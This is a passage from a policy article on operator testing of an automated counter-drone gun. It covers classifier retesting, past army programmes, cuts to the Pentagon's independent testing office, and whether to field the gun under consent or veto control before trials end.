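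Officials should also write rules in advance for retesting the system after updates. After a change to the classifier, testers could replay recorded tracks through the old and new versions overnight and list every label that differs. If any differences lie on the inspection drones' route or in places where the crew has learned to double-check, operators should repeat the relevant scenarios. Replay can't test a new screen, a new alert sound or a smaller crew, so those changes always require tests with people.

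### Programmes that changed after operators tested them

The best-documented case similar to the depot gun is the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which links radars and launchers and was meant to replace Patriot's command system. According to CSIS, a test in spring 2016 showed that its software was immature and unstable, and that operators couldn't coordinate effectively with the authorities who approve engagements and identify aircraft. Similar communication failures contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003.

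The army delayed the system until the contractor had fixed the software, which took nearly four years according to C4ISRNET's *Major missile defense command system heads toward a critical test* (2019). Defense News' *US Army’s delayed battle command system begins operational testing* (2022) reports that more software problems then postponed the initial operational test, which was under way by February 2022. The test changed the software and the schedule, but none of these accounts describes a change to the operators' screen. The case is therefore better evidence that a user test can stop an unready system than that it improves an interface.

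The Command Post Computing Environment, which brings several army systems together in a single interface, is a clearer example of narrower use, although it isn't a weapon. C4ISRNET's *Here are the Pentagon’s issues with the Army’s new command post* (2020) reports that soldiers in the operational test preferred the concept to the existing systems, but that DOT&E judged the software not operationally effective or suitable, and not survivable under cyberattack. In July 2019 the army allowed it only in two divisions, two brigades and the units taking part in one exercise. According to DOT&E, wider fielding depended on fixing the main deficiencies, and the army planned to verify the fixes in a laboratory test. DefenseScoop reported that DOT&E later found the software operationally effective.

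Refusal is rarer, but in 1985 the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York, an army anti-aircraft gun, after disappointing operational tests. By then the army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

### Who can run the tests independently

The company that makes the gun knows the most about it and has the strongest reason to want it to pass. The army's test command is separate from the office that buys the gun, but both answer to army leaders who may have promised the gun to commanders. DOT&E is further removed because its director reports to the secretary of defense and Congress. For weapons on its oversight list, DOT&E approves operational test plans and assesses the results. According to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York had failed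 tests.

Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. Only 106 of the original posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the loss of staff was somewhat smaller than the loss of posts. The group covering land warfare, the natural one to oversee an army gun, went from 19 posts to five.

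The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. That works out to about 2.1 programmes per post before the cuts and 3.8 after the partial recovery. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. But staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, including some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

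Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the staff identified gaps in electronic warfare, which matter for counter-drone weapons because enemies will try to jam them. It also notes that GAO found a higher risk of undocumented problems but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

The office might never scrutinise a counter-drone gun. In February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

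More cuts may follow. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $336.1 million for operational testing in fiscal year 2026 and a proposed $112.4 million for 2027. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Congress still hasn't agreed on total spending and faces a December 11 deadline. The law requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, and Warren argues in her letter that the Pentagon isn't complying.

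Outsiders also know less about the results. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. An official explained the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The concern is plausible, since a report that operators miss attackers in snow would interest an enemy. But much of what the public knows about the problems with IBCS and the command-post software comes from DOT&E's published findings. The office could publish whether a weapon passed while withholding the conditions in which it fails.

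Bringing testers in earlier would partly make up for a smaller office, because they could influence a design before it became expensive to change. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon require this, along with repeated testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one to the navy on formal agreements for getting users' feedback. Warren's letter says that the Pentagon had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

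### The cost of delay

Testing takes time, and soldiers can die waiting for a weapon. Hegseth defended his wider changes by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument works better for a radio delayed by paperwork than for an untested interface, because an operator who misunderstands the weapon is an operational risk from the first day.

Whether the depot should wait a month for a trial depends partly on how heavily it is attacked that month. In a quiet month, the untested gun would destroy about 17 hostile drones and fire at about 20 harmless objects. If the trial led to a redesign that halved the mistaken shots, the depot would avoid about 590 over the remaining 59 months of the gun's five-year life. That is a strong case for waiting, unless the 17 drones would do much more damage than those mistakes. In the month of the major attack,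 the gun would destroy about 430 hostile drones and fire at only about 10 harmless objects, so a commander would be right to want it at once.

The trial might also find no problems, in which case the only benefit of the delay would be greater confidence. Testers can shorten the delay by preparing the scenarios while engineers are still building the gun. Twenty operators who each need a two-hour session and a night shift could finish in about two weeks on two simulators. Recruiting them, analysing the results and fixing any problems would take longer.

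If the threat is urgent, the army could field the gun under consent control while it continues trials of veto control, much as it let a few units use the command-post software. This would give the depot some protection against ordinary raids, but less against a mass attack, when requests for approval would queue up. The permission should have an end date, because without one nobody has much reason to finish the trials, and the first commander to face a mass attack will be tempted to switch to veto control anyway.
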